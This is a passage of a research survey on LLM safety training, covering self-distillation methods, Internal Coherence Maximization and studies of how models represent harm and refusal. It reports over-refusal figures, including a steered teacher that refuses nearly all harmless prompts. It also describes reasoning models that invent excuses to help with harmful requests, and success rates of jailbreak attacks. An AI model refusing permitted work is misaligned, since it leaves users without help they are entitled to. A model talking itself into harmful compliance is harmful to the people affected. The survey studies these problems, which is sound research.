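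The figures are also inconsistent with a claim that over-refusal did not rise with flip rate. On WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen3-1.7B refused almost none of the prompts after training with the weakest instruction, 8.8% with the middle one and 19.0% with the strongest. The other two models also refused far more with either stronger instruction than with the weakest.

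A smaller problem is that the search used prompts from HarmBench, which is also one of the final test sets. Picking one instruction out of 30 leaves limited room for overfitting, but StrongReject and WildJailbreak provide cleaner evidence.

### OPSA against ThinkSafe on five models

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models on the SafeChain prompts with both methods, updating all the weights. Their safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates: harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest and WildBenign. The reasoning score averages the results of five tests of mathematics, science and coding.

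| Starting model | Safety: ThinkSafe | Safety: OPSA | WildBenign refusals: ThinkSafe | WildBenign refusals: OPSA | Reasoning: before training | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | Reasoning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.69 | 88.18 | 24.44 | 7.62 | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.85 | 92.90 | 7.62 | 20.79 | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.08 | 96.38 | 14.92 | 11.27 | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
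| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.23 | 78.08 | 26.98 | 8.73 | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 90.80 | 93.12 | 14.60 | 8.10 | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe by an average of 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 on reasoning. The safety gain was largest on the smallest models and almost disappeared on Qwen3-8B, where OPSA's average rate of harmful responses was slightly higher than ThinkSafe's.

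On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA cut harmful responses from 13.8% to 3.9% on average, but the share of WildBenign prompts the model refused went from zero to 20.79%. The safety score still rose because it counts three tests of harm and two of over-refusal. A developer who cares more about answering harmless requests might prefer the ThinkSafe version.

OPSA didn't eliminate the safety tax either. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score fell from 51.72 to 47.98 after training, and both R1-Distill models' scores fell slightly. Averaged over the five models, the score fell by about 0.4 points with OPSA and about 3.5 with ThinkSafe.

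Much of OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where OPSA averaged 8.7 points more. On the two mathematics tests, the gaps were 0.9 and 1.5 points. The HumanEval scores may partly reflect the format or length of the answers. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain's responses raised its HumanEval score by almost 10 points, nearly as much as OPSA did, although those responses came from an outside teacher and had nothing to do with programming.

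Fu and colleagues also tested four kinds of attack. OPSA did best against attacks that make the model start its response as if it had already agreed to help, beating ThinkSafe on all five models. This fits the idea that the model learns to recover from a bad opening. Results against jailbreaks written by people were mixed. When an automated attacker kept revising its request based on the model's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

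A low average attack success rate can also hide weaknesses. After OPSA training, Qwen3-8B resisted more than 99% of attempts that used human-written jailbreaks, but for most of the harmful behaviours tested, at least one of several hundred attempts succeeded.

Liu and colleagues provide a useful check because they were promoting a third method and reran both of these from the published code. On three models, OPSA's rate of safe responses to harmful prompts was 4 to 23 percentage points higher than ThinkSafe's, but it also refused two to four times as many harmless prompts. Its reasoning score was slightly lower on two models and slightly higher on the third, always by less than a point. These results seem to support the improvement in safety but not the improvement in reasoning.

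### What the extra computing time buys

Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison of ThinkSafe with two other methods on Qwen3-0.6B. The first was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how they score relative to one another. A guard model supplied the safety score. The second was on-policy self-distillation with ThinkSafe's plain refusal instruction. As before, the failure rate combines harmful responses and refusals of safe prompts.

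| Method | Hours | Failure rate | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.65% | 43.97% |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 3.45 | 26.4% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9% | 45.7% |

The hours for ThinkSafe include generating the data. The on-policy methods are slower because the student has to write new responses throughout training, and a reasoning model's responses are long.

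Both research groups found that models trained with on-policy self-distillation were safer and reasoned better than those trained with ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues measured gains of only 0.75 points in safety and 1.7 in reasoning, which they don't consider worth twelve times the computing time. Fu and colleagues found much larger gains on the same model but don't report training times.

Their set-ups differed in several ways that probably favoured each group's own method. Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, used reverse KL and gave the teacher no instruction for benign prompts. Fu and colleagues updated all the weights, mixed the two KL directions and gave the teacher one instruction chosen for its high flip rate and a second for benign prompts. Fu and colleagues also limited responses in the mathematics and coding tests to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 in Lee and colleagues' reasoning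 tests. The shorter limit may favour models that reason briefly.

Full fine-tuning made a large difference to ThinkSafe. Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to 40.4% of HarmBench prompts after Lee and colleagues' training and to 7.6% after Fu and colleagues' version. Fu and colleagues' version also had the high refusal rates on WildBenign, but Lee and colleagues didn't use that test.

On benign prompts, a variant called ThinkSafe + KL trains the student to match the frozen model's full probabilities on responses that the frozen model wrote in advance. It was safer than on-policy self-distillation, reasoned almost as well, and took less than a tenth of the time. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to on-policy training may therefore come from matching probabilities instead of finished text. However, this result comes from one very small model.

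The time difference might also shrink with less data. Fu and colleagues found that OPSA still beat ThinkSafe by 8.3 points on safety when they trained Qwen3-0.6B on a tenth of the prompts. If training time is roughly proportional to the number of prompts, this would cut it from 37.2 hours to under four.

### EOPSA trains on a few tokens per response

EOPSA saves time by cutting responses short. Every 50 training steps, Liu and colleagues measure the teacher rescue rate at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens. They then limit the student's responses to the longest of these lengths at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of responses. In their main experiment, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 at step 50, as the student became safer.

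EOPSA also ignores most of the tokens that remain. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, but most of these tokens were unrelated to safety. An instruction to refuse also changes the teacher's style, and training on every token passes that style on to the student. EOPSA keeps only the positions where the teacher's most likely word marks a shift towards caution. Examples are "But" where the student would have written "The", "check" in place of "make", and explicit words such as "illegal". The words come from lists that GPT-4o compiled for each model family before training.

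EOPSA trains on about 2% of tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, that was roughly 7 tokens per response, compared with 797 for OPSA. EOPSA still did better than OPSA on the three models where Liu and colleagues compared them, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on safety and 0.7 to 1.8 points on reasoning. Compared with ordinary on-policy self-distillation on the same amount of data, it halved the time spent writing responses and cut the rest of the training time by 28%. It did not solve over-refusal. After EOPSA training, R1-Distill-7B refused 14.4% of safe XSTest prompts, twice as many as after OPSA.

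One control experiment suggests that the choice of tokens matters less than the method's description implies, because training on a random 2% of positions kept most of the safety improvement. With responses limited to 128 tokens, random selection gave a safety rate of 80.4%, compared with 84.2% for training on all positions. Choosing the 2% with the largest divergence gave 85.3%, and EOPSA's word lists did best at 90.0%.

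Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the frozen teacher with the latest version of the student every 100 steps, without EOPSA's two additions. Safety rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. Training has already altered each new teacher, so changes unrelated to safety can build up along with the refusals.

### PolicyAlign starts from a written policy

OPSA and EOPSA need a collection of harmful prompts, which may not exist for a new kind of risk. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written safety policy instead. A strong outside model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and writes prompts that would violate it. The teacher reads the policy while scoring the student's responses, and the student learns to follow the policy without seeing it.

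Some of the invented prompts are useless, for instance because the student already refuses them. To find the useful ones, Wu and colleagues collect a response from the student and another from the teacher, and calculate how probable the student finds each:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|y_S|}\log p_\theta(y_S|x)-\frac{1}{|y_T|}\log p_\theta(y_T|x).$$

Here $y_S$ is the student's response and $y_T$ the teacher's, and dividing by length gives an average per token. If the student gives its own tokens a typical probability of 0.8 and the teacher's tokens 0.3, the score is $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If it gives both the same typical probability, the score is zero. PolicyAlign trains on the prompts with the highest scores. The score measures any difference between the two responses, so it may also select prompts where the policy mostly changes the teacher's style, the same problem that EOPSA's word lists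 address.

Wu and colleagues tested three ordinary assistants that don't reason at length. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful responses on four test sets fell from 31.5% to 7.0%. The share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered also fell, from 94.4% to 88.8%, while its score on general knowledge, science and mathematics rose slightly, from 43.8% to 44.6%. SFT on the outside model's responses reduced the harmful-response rate to 8.0%, but it also lowered the general score to 38.0%. The two methods also trained on responses written by different models, so on-policy training may not explain all of the difference in results.

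The trained model was also much safer than the original model with the policy in its input, which gave harmful responses 19.3% of the time. The two did equally well on plain harmful requests and differed only on disguised ones. Perhaps the trained model learned to refuse from plain requests, where the policy works well, and then also refused disguised requests, where the policy alone often failed. A distilled model can therefore do better than its prompted teacher on prompts unlike those in its training data.

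### SafeSteer changes the teacher from the inside

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, found that instructions didn't produce refusals reliably enough, so they changed the teacher's internal calculations instead. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers compared these activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find a "refusal direction", a list of numbers $d$ that separates the two. At one layer, they add it to the activations $h$ for every token:

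$$h^*=h+d.$$

Across four models and seven test sets, this teacher gave harmful responses at most 0.07% of the time, while a teacher with a written instruction reached 4.46% on one model. But Li and colleagues tested only one instruction, which told the model to be "safety-conscious" and never produce harmful content. It had almost no effect on the model with the 4.46% rate. OPSA's weakest instruction also failed, but its strongest worked well. Li and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a generic instruction can be unreliable, not that all instructions are.

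The steered teacher has a serious fault of its own, refusing between 95% and 100% of 805 harmless prompts across the four models. It declined to say who Larry Page is and described cleaning a showerhead as unsafe.

The students refused fewer than 4% of the same prompts. SafeSteer trains them only on 100 harmful prompts, so they never learn to match the teacher on harmless ones. It also compares the probabilities of just 50 tokens, mostly words that begin or explain a refusal. To choose these tokens, SafeSteer has the steered teacher refuse a set of harmless prompts. At each position in those refusals, it counts a vote for the tokens that the teacher makes much more likely than the starting model does.

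The list has to contain the right words. When the original Llama-3-8B, rather than the steered teacher, wrote the text for the vote, line breaks dominated the list. Training with that list raised the model's rate of harmful responses on one test set from 1% to 75%.

With the proper list, SafeSteer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful responses from 4.6% to 1.5% without lowering its general abilities, but reduced Llama-3-8B's only from 3.8% to 3.5%. All four models were already fairly safe on these tests, so they had little room to improve. The method requires a model that can already refuse, because otherwise there is no refusal direction to find.

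Li and colleagues got better mathematics and coding results with reverse KL, but Liu and colleagues found forward KL better for safety and reasoning. The results may differ because SafeSteer compares only 50 tokens at each position, while EOPSA compares hundreds.

### The six inputs

The student writes the responses in all four methods, but OPSA also relies on an outside model for instructions, EOPSA for word lists, and PolicyAlign for prompts.

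| Input | OPSA | EOPSA | PolicyAlign | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | SafeChain | Part of SafeChain | A strong outside model, from the policy | 100 harmful prompts from an existing dataset; 320 others to build the teacher |
| Prompt labels | WildJailbreak's categories, by way of SafeChain | The same | All harmful by design | The existing datasets |
| Rules | A refusal instruction by GPT-5.5 and a second instruction for benign prompts | A refusal instruction | A written safety policy | No written rules; a refusal direction from the starting model |
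| Responses | The student, during training | The student, during training | The student, during training | The student, during training |
| Filter | None for responses; flip rate selects the instruction | A limit on length and GPT-4o's word lists | The student's own probabilities select the prompts | A list of 50 tokens from the starting model and its steered copy |
| Final evaluation | Public test sets, with Llama Guard judging harm and WildGuard refusals | Public test sets, with Llama Guard judging harm | Public test sets | Public test sets, mostly with Llama Guard judging harm |

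## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels found without human judgments

Most of the recent methods start from models that already refuse many dangerous requests, and usually take their harmful and benign labels from an existing dataset. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead gets its labels from a pretrained model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, at Anthropic and several other institutions, introduced it in June 2025 in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. They intended it for future models whose work people can't judge reliably, because training such a model on human labels might teach it to tell people what they want to hear.

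ICM labels claims about existing responses, such as "response A is more harmless than response B", but doesn't write responses. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The hope is that such a set reflects a single concept the model already learned in pretraining.

### Scoring a whole set of labels

Let $x_i$ be a claim and $y_i$ its label, true or false. To test one label, ICM puts all the other labelled claims in the model's input, adds $x_i$ at the end, and reads off the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. The score for a full set of labels $D$ is

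$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log p_0\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D),$$

where $p_0$ is the pretrained model, $I(D)$ is the number of contradictions and $\alpha$ is a weight. Wen and colleagues call the sum "mutual predictability". A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both marked true, or two different answers to one mathematics problem both marked correct.

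Without the second term, the easiest way to get a high score is to give every example the same label. A model shown a hundred claims all marked true will confidently predict "true" for the next one, regardless of its content.

A small example, adapted from the original work, shows how the two terms interact. It has four response pairs, each with the claim that the first response is more harmless than the second. In pair 1, the first response lies and the second is honest; pair 2 reverses them. In pair 3, the first response cheats on a programming test and the second writes correct code; pair 4 reverses them. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1.

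| Labels for pairs 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

Marking everything true gives the most predictable labels but loses two points for contradictions, so the sensible labels in the second row score highest. The third row reverses every judgment. Its labels contain no contradictions and still fit together, because they consistently favor the worse response. They score lower only because the model has learned what "harmless" normally means, so the wording of the claim matters a great deal. The labels in the last row favor both honesty and cheating, a combination that is hard for the model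 to predict.

### The search

With 2,000 claims there are $2^{2000}$ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't score them all. It starts by giving random labels to eight claims and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a claim, which may be new or already labelled.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
3. Repair any contradiction by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
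4. Compare the new score with the old one, and decide whether to accept the change.

Suppose the random start marks pair 1 true, so that lying counts as more harmless than honesty. The search then draws pair 4 and correctly marks it true. Next it draws pair 2, which the model also marks true, contradicting pair 1. The repair step compares the two consistent options. Because pair 4's label already favours good behaviour, the option that favours honesty probably scores higher, which would change pair 1 to false.

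The acceptance rule comes from simulated annealing, a search technique. ICM always accepts a change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score by an amount $d$, ICM accepts it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ drops from 10 to 0.01 during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start, a 0.7% chance when $T$ reaches 1, and practically zero chance by the end. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a set of labels that no single change can improve.

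After the search, SFT trains the same pretrained model to give each label without seeing the others. In context distillation terms, the rest of the labelled data is the privileged context.

The repair step was essential for comparing responses. When the researchers removed the consistency requirement, labels for one set of response pairs almost always collapsed into a single answer, though this rarely happened on a test of common misconceptions.

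### Four tests with Llama models

The researchers tried ICM on four tasks, using pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the rest:

- GSM8K verification: is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct?
- TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question about a common misconception true?
- Alpaca: which of two responses is more helpful and harmless?
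- Author gender: which of two blog posts did a man write?

The first three tasks had between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples each. For comparison with an external teacher, the researchers also had GPT-4o label every example ten times and took the majority answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on each set of labels.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
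|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset, including crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |

The untrained models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca when asked directly. ICM therefore closed nearly all of the gap between these scores and those reached with the correct labels. It also did better than GPT-4o's labels on every task. Its lead over crowdworkers on Alpaca is modest, about 23 of the 933 test pairs.

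The gender task simulates the situation that motivated the work, where the model is better than the people supervising it. Five native English speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing labelled the same kind of pairs and were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for ICM, so their labels would have been a poor source of training data.

Of the four datasets, only Alpaca deals directly with harm, and it mixes harmlessness with helpfulness. None of the four involves judging whether a request is dangerous.

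### A reward model for Claude

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant. Their first version, with Claude 3 Haiku as the reward model and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the assistant, beat its human-supervised counterparts. The preference model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluated the assistants.

The researchers later ran a similar experiment with the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Its pretrained version labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. Each reward model then guided 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and general instructions.

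Such examples can be thousands of tokens long, so thousands of them won't fit in the model's input. A version of ICM that uses less compute divides the data into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and uses the trained model to relabel the part left out. When labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained with self-made labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, perhaps because human labels are more reliable where answers are clearly right or wrong.

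Claude 4 Opus's production reward model, not people, scored the assistants' responses to prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Human preferences very probably shaped that reward model, so they may have influenced the evaluation even though they were absent from the labels. The experiment also had no separate test for over-refusal, which a reward model might score highly if it rewards cautious wording.

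The results for the reward models were less favourable to ICM than the results for the assistants. On RewardBench, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels averaged 79% accuracy, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better. The human labels helped most on two difficult sets of questions, where the model trained on them reached 66% accuracy and most of the other reward models scored close to chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels did slightly better than human labels.

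This is the opposite of what one would hope for, since the method is meant for models that people can no longer supervise well. The researchers still expect ICM to do better than human labels once models are broadly better than people at the tasks. That may be right, but the Claude experiments don't yet show it. They do show a clear benefit when human labels are scarce. 5,000 self-made labels beat 512 human ones by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

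### A preference that ICM can't find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person with an idiosyncratic liking for poems about the sun. When ICM labeled which poems that person would prefer, it did no better than chance.

A better search wouldn't have helped ICM label the poems by whether they mention the sun. Many other labellings, such as by quality, also fit together well, and nothing in the unlabelled data favours this one. ICM can find a concept only if it is "salient", meaning that the model readily uses it to make sense of the examples. A model may be able to tell which poems mention the sun and still not label them that way.

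Many safety rules resemble the preference for sun poems. A platform in one country may have to remove election polls during the last week of a campaign. A government may have banned a new drug after the model's pretraining ended, or a company may let its assistant discuss medicine doses only below a limit set by its lawyers. Given unlabelled conversations and the word "harmless", ICM would probably label all three kinds of case by the model's general idea of harm, so the labels would look consistent but wouldn't reflect the specific rule.

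The claim can include the rule, as in "response A follows the policy on election polls better than response B". The model then only has to apply the rule. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM with a written constitution in this way, but add that people would still need to check whether the model interprets the constitution as intended. They accept that their method doesn't remove the need for human input, because it gives limited control over how the trained model behaves.

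### What makes the labels work

To check whether the model needs accurate labels at all, the researchers corrupted labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The corrupted sets always did clearly worse as examples in the model's input. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated the comparison on predictions of how different groups answer two opinion surveys. On both surveys, the coherent set gave test accuracy about eight points higher than an equally accurate corrupted set.

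Random errors conflict with the pattern the model would otherwise infer, while ICM's errors tend to be ones the model would make anyway. Coherent labels may therefore help partly because they don't conflict with that pattern. This helps draw out the model's existing knowledge, but it also means that the remaining errors are systematic and won't cancel out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when coherence improves accuracy.

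*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, an early 2026 paper by other researchers (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), compared ICM's published results with those of much simpler procedures on the same datasets. The researchers measured how much of the gap each procedure closed between the untrained model's score and the score with correct labels. If the untrained model scores 50% and correct labels give 70%, a method that reaches 66% has closed 80% of the gap.

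Putting two examples with random labels in the input closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. The labels carried no information, so the benefit came from showing the model the subject and format of the question. A second procedure, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. Bootstrapping with contradictions removed after each round closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning.

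Bootstrapping probably raises mutual predictability too, because each new label depends on earlier ones. Coherence may therefore still matter, but these results suggest that the elaborate search adds little on these tasks. A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the LessWrong post announcing ICM, tried to replicate the method and reached a similar view. The commenter thought that consistency and the named concept, such as "truthfulness", mattered more than the search. On a collection of everyday dilemmas with no agreed answers, the commenter's version separated restraint and self-care from boldness and duty, which is a reasonable division but not one that anybody had asked for.

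Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results:

- When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On author gender, accuracy peaked at 65% and slid to 60%. They confirmed their settings with the original researchers, and other people told them of similar trouble. Without correct labels, a developer can't tell when to stop.
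- On TruthfulQA, the consistency check uses the correct answers. It forces all false answers to a question to share one label. One question asks for Europe's biggest city that isn't a capital, and its false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that is sure about London then gets the others right for free.
- A stray space at the end of each prompt made the untrained models look worse than they were. On author gender, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model, not 65%, which leaves much less for ICM to improve.

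The TruthfulQA problem matters most for the claim of needing no supervision, because that was the task where ICM gained the most.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Each step of the search recomputes the probability of every label assigned so far, so checking 256 examples once each takes roughly 33,000 runs of the model. This took hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

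The simple methods also fell behind training on correct labels when there was more data. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 more percentage points. Most of the self-labelled versions gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that the model learns new things in large training runs, while self-made labels can only bring out what it already knows. They didn't test ICM itself at that size.

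### Harder conditions

The original tests were also unusually easy. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every question had an answer, and no other pattern in the data stood out more than the right one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Because ICM takes so much compute, they instead tested bootstrapping without a consistency check, along with several methods that read the model's activations. Their results give reason to doubt that ICM would work as well without these advantages, but they didn't test ICM itself.

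The first experiments tested misleading features. In one, the model had to choose the correct solution to a mathematics problem after reading that a professor favoured one of the two, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 when one solution had extra exclamation marks, and less than 2 after a change of tense, presumably because a professor's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation does.

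In another test, Canavan and colleagues used the methods to label whether statements collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. The labels from almost every method, including bootstrapping, matched the speaker's political leaning better than the statements' accuracy. This is worse than the problem with the poems, because here the prompt named the right concept and the model still sorted by a different one. Naming a safety rule in the prompt may therefore not be enough if something else in the data is more prominent. Bootstrapping did better at labeling news comments for sexual explicitness, where it was the only method whose labels matched explicitness more closely than general toxicity.

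Safety data is usually unbalanced, because most requests or actions are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious file. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A classifier trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

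Performance was already poor when half the examples were malicious. In their own summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this to features such as answer length.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct label. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. Canavan and colleagues divided the spread of scores within the mathematics problems by the spread across the whole mixture, on a scale where equal confidence in both subjects gives 50%. No unsupervised method reached 60%. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. This failure would be a particular problem for a developer labelling safety data, because many borderline requests also depend on values,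 and the developer couldn't tell that from the labels.

Combining several classifiers or adding some easy labelled examples helped in some cases, but never reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check against.

### Moral judgments and the values of particular groups

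*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, is the follow-up closest to safety labelling. They used ICM itself, on four pretrained models, to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". With every model, ICM's labels matched the human labels on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday judgments collected from crowdworkers. Chat versions of the same models did worse.

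Accuracy depended on the kind of moral question. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense cases but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two events was more pleasant. The 70-billion-parameter model reached 82% on the pleasantness comparisons. Common-sense wrongs, such as feeding a neighbour's dog spoiled meat, are probably closer to what "harmful" means in most safety data. But the human labels come from particular groups of crowdworkers, so high agreement means the model has learned those people's norms.

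Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut errors on statements about human rights to 4.1%, from 11.97% for the pretrained models and 9.85% for the chat versions. This result is harder to interpret because the test measures how consistently a model affirms the same rights for 213 social groups, so the desired answer is always "true". A method that tends to give every statement the same label has an advantage on this test, regardless of what the model understands about rights.

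Mahbub and colleagues found more encouraging results on local norms. They used ICM to have Llama 3.1 70B label survey questions as people from a given country would answer them, then used those labels as examples when predicting answers to new questions. Accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. A model can therefore recover values that differ from its default if the prompt names a group that its training data covers well enough.

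The averages include some failures. ICM's labels brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and predictions for Brazil got worse. With the small model OLMo-3-7B, the labels did more harm than good on three of four datasets. For groups the model had learned little about, Mahbub and colleagues added human answers to the questions where ICM's labels were least predictable. This helped more than adding the same number of human answers to arbitrary questions, so ICM can at least help choose which questions people should label when the budget is small.

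### The six inputs

ICM replaces human response labels, but people or existing datasets still supply the claims to be labelled and the concept to look for.

| Input | Llama experiments | Claude 4 Sonnet experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Existing datasets | Anthropic's data for training assistants |
| Prompt labels | None | None |
| Rules | A short claim written by the researchers, and consistency rules that used the correct answers on TruthfulQA | One sentence naming helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and a consistency rule |
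| Responses | Existing datasets | Already in the preference data; the assistant writes its own during reinforcement learning |
| Filter | None; the pretrained model labels every example, and a repair step removes contradictions | A reward model trained on the pretrained model's own labels |
| Final evaluation | The datasets' own labels | Claude 4 Opus's production reward model, on RewardBench prompts |

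## What the model must already know

ICM can only find a concept that the pretrained model already uses readily, which is why it couldn't label the poems about the sun. The methods that produce refusals assume that the starting model can already recognise a harmful request and write a safe response, even if it normally complies.

This assumption combines four abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Take a request for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers:

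| Ability | How it shows | A method that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Representing harm | The model's activations resemble those for other harmful requests | SafeSteer |
| Stating it | The model outputs "unsafe" when asked to classify the request | SGASA |
| Writing a safe response | The model writes a clear refusal when told to refuse | ThinkSafe |
| Acting unprompted | The model refuses when it reads only the request | Consistency training (described below), for plainly worded requests |

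Self-distillation has most to offer a model that can do everything in the table except act unprompted.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes formatting that follows the instruction. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer were close to those for harmful requests it refused. By the end of the input, they were closer to those for harmless requests it answered. For harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, the activations shifted the other way, toward those for harmful requests it refused.

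The researchers extracted a "harmfulness direction" from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No", so the model could refuse a request while classifying it as harmless.

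A classifier built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Refusal is therefore a poor measure of what a model can recognise as harmful. However, attacks can weaken the signal too. *HARC* (2026), which also finds two separable directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the answer begins.

These experiments used models that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse, so they can't show where the harmfulness signal came from. The harmfulness direction also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a model may represent one kind of harm well and another badly.

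### Recognising harm only when asked

Many models don't seem to check for harm unless asked. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tests models on harmless tasks that come with harmful text. Telling models to skip a safety check barely changed their behaviour, but telling them to do one first cut harmful responses below 5% for several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model's judgment matched its action more than 93% of the time.

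For these models, stating the judgment was nearly enough to make them act on it. Reasoning models often state it and then help anyway.

### Models that talk themselves into helping

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These were safety-trained assistants that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or programming, with no harmful material. On the 313 prompts in StrongReject, the original assistants gave harmful responses less than 5% of the time, compared with 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The judge used a five-point scale with a threshold of 2, near the safe end, so some of these responses may have been only mildly harmful.

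The models often invented excuses that the user had not offered. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one reasoned that the request might come from a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others assumed a request was hypothetical, looked for a benefit in answering it, or speculated about legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of argument an attacker would normally supply.

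They used GPT-5 to find such sentences in the models' reasoning, after checking it against 250 hand-labelled examples. Self-jailbreaking occurred in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

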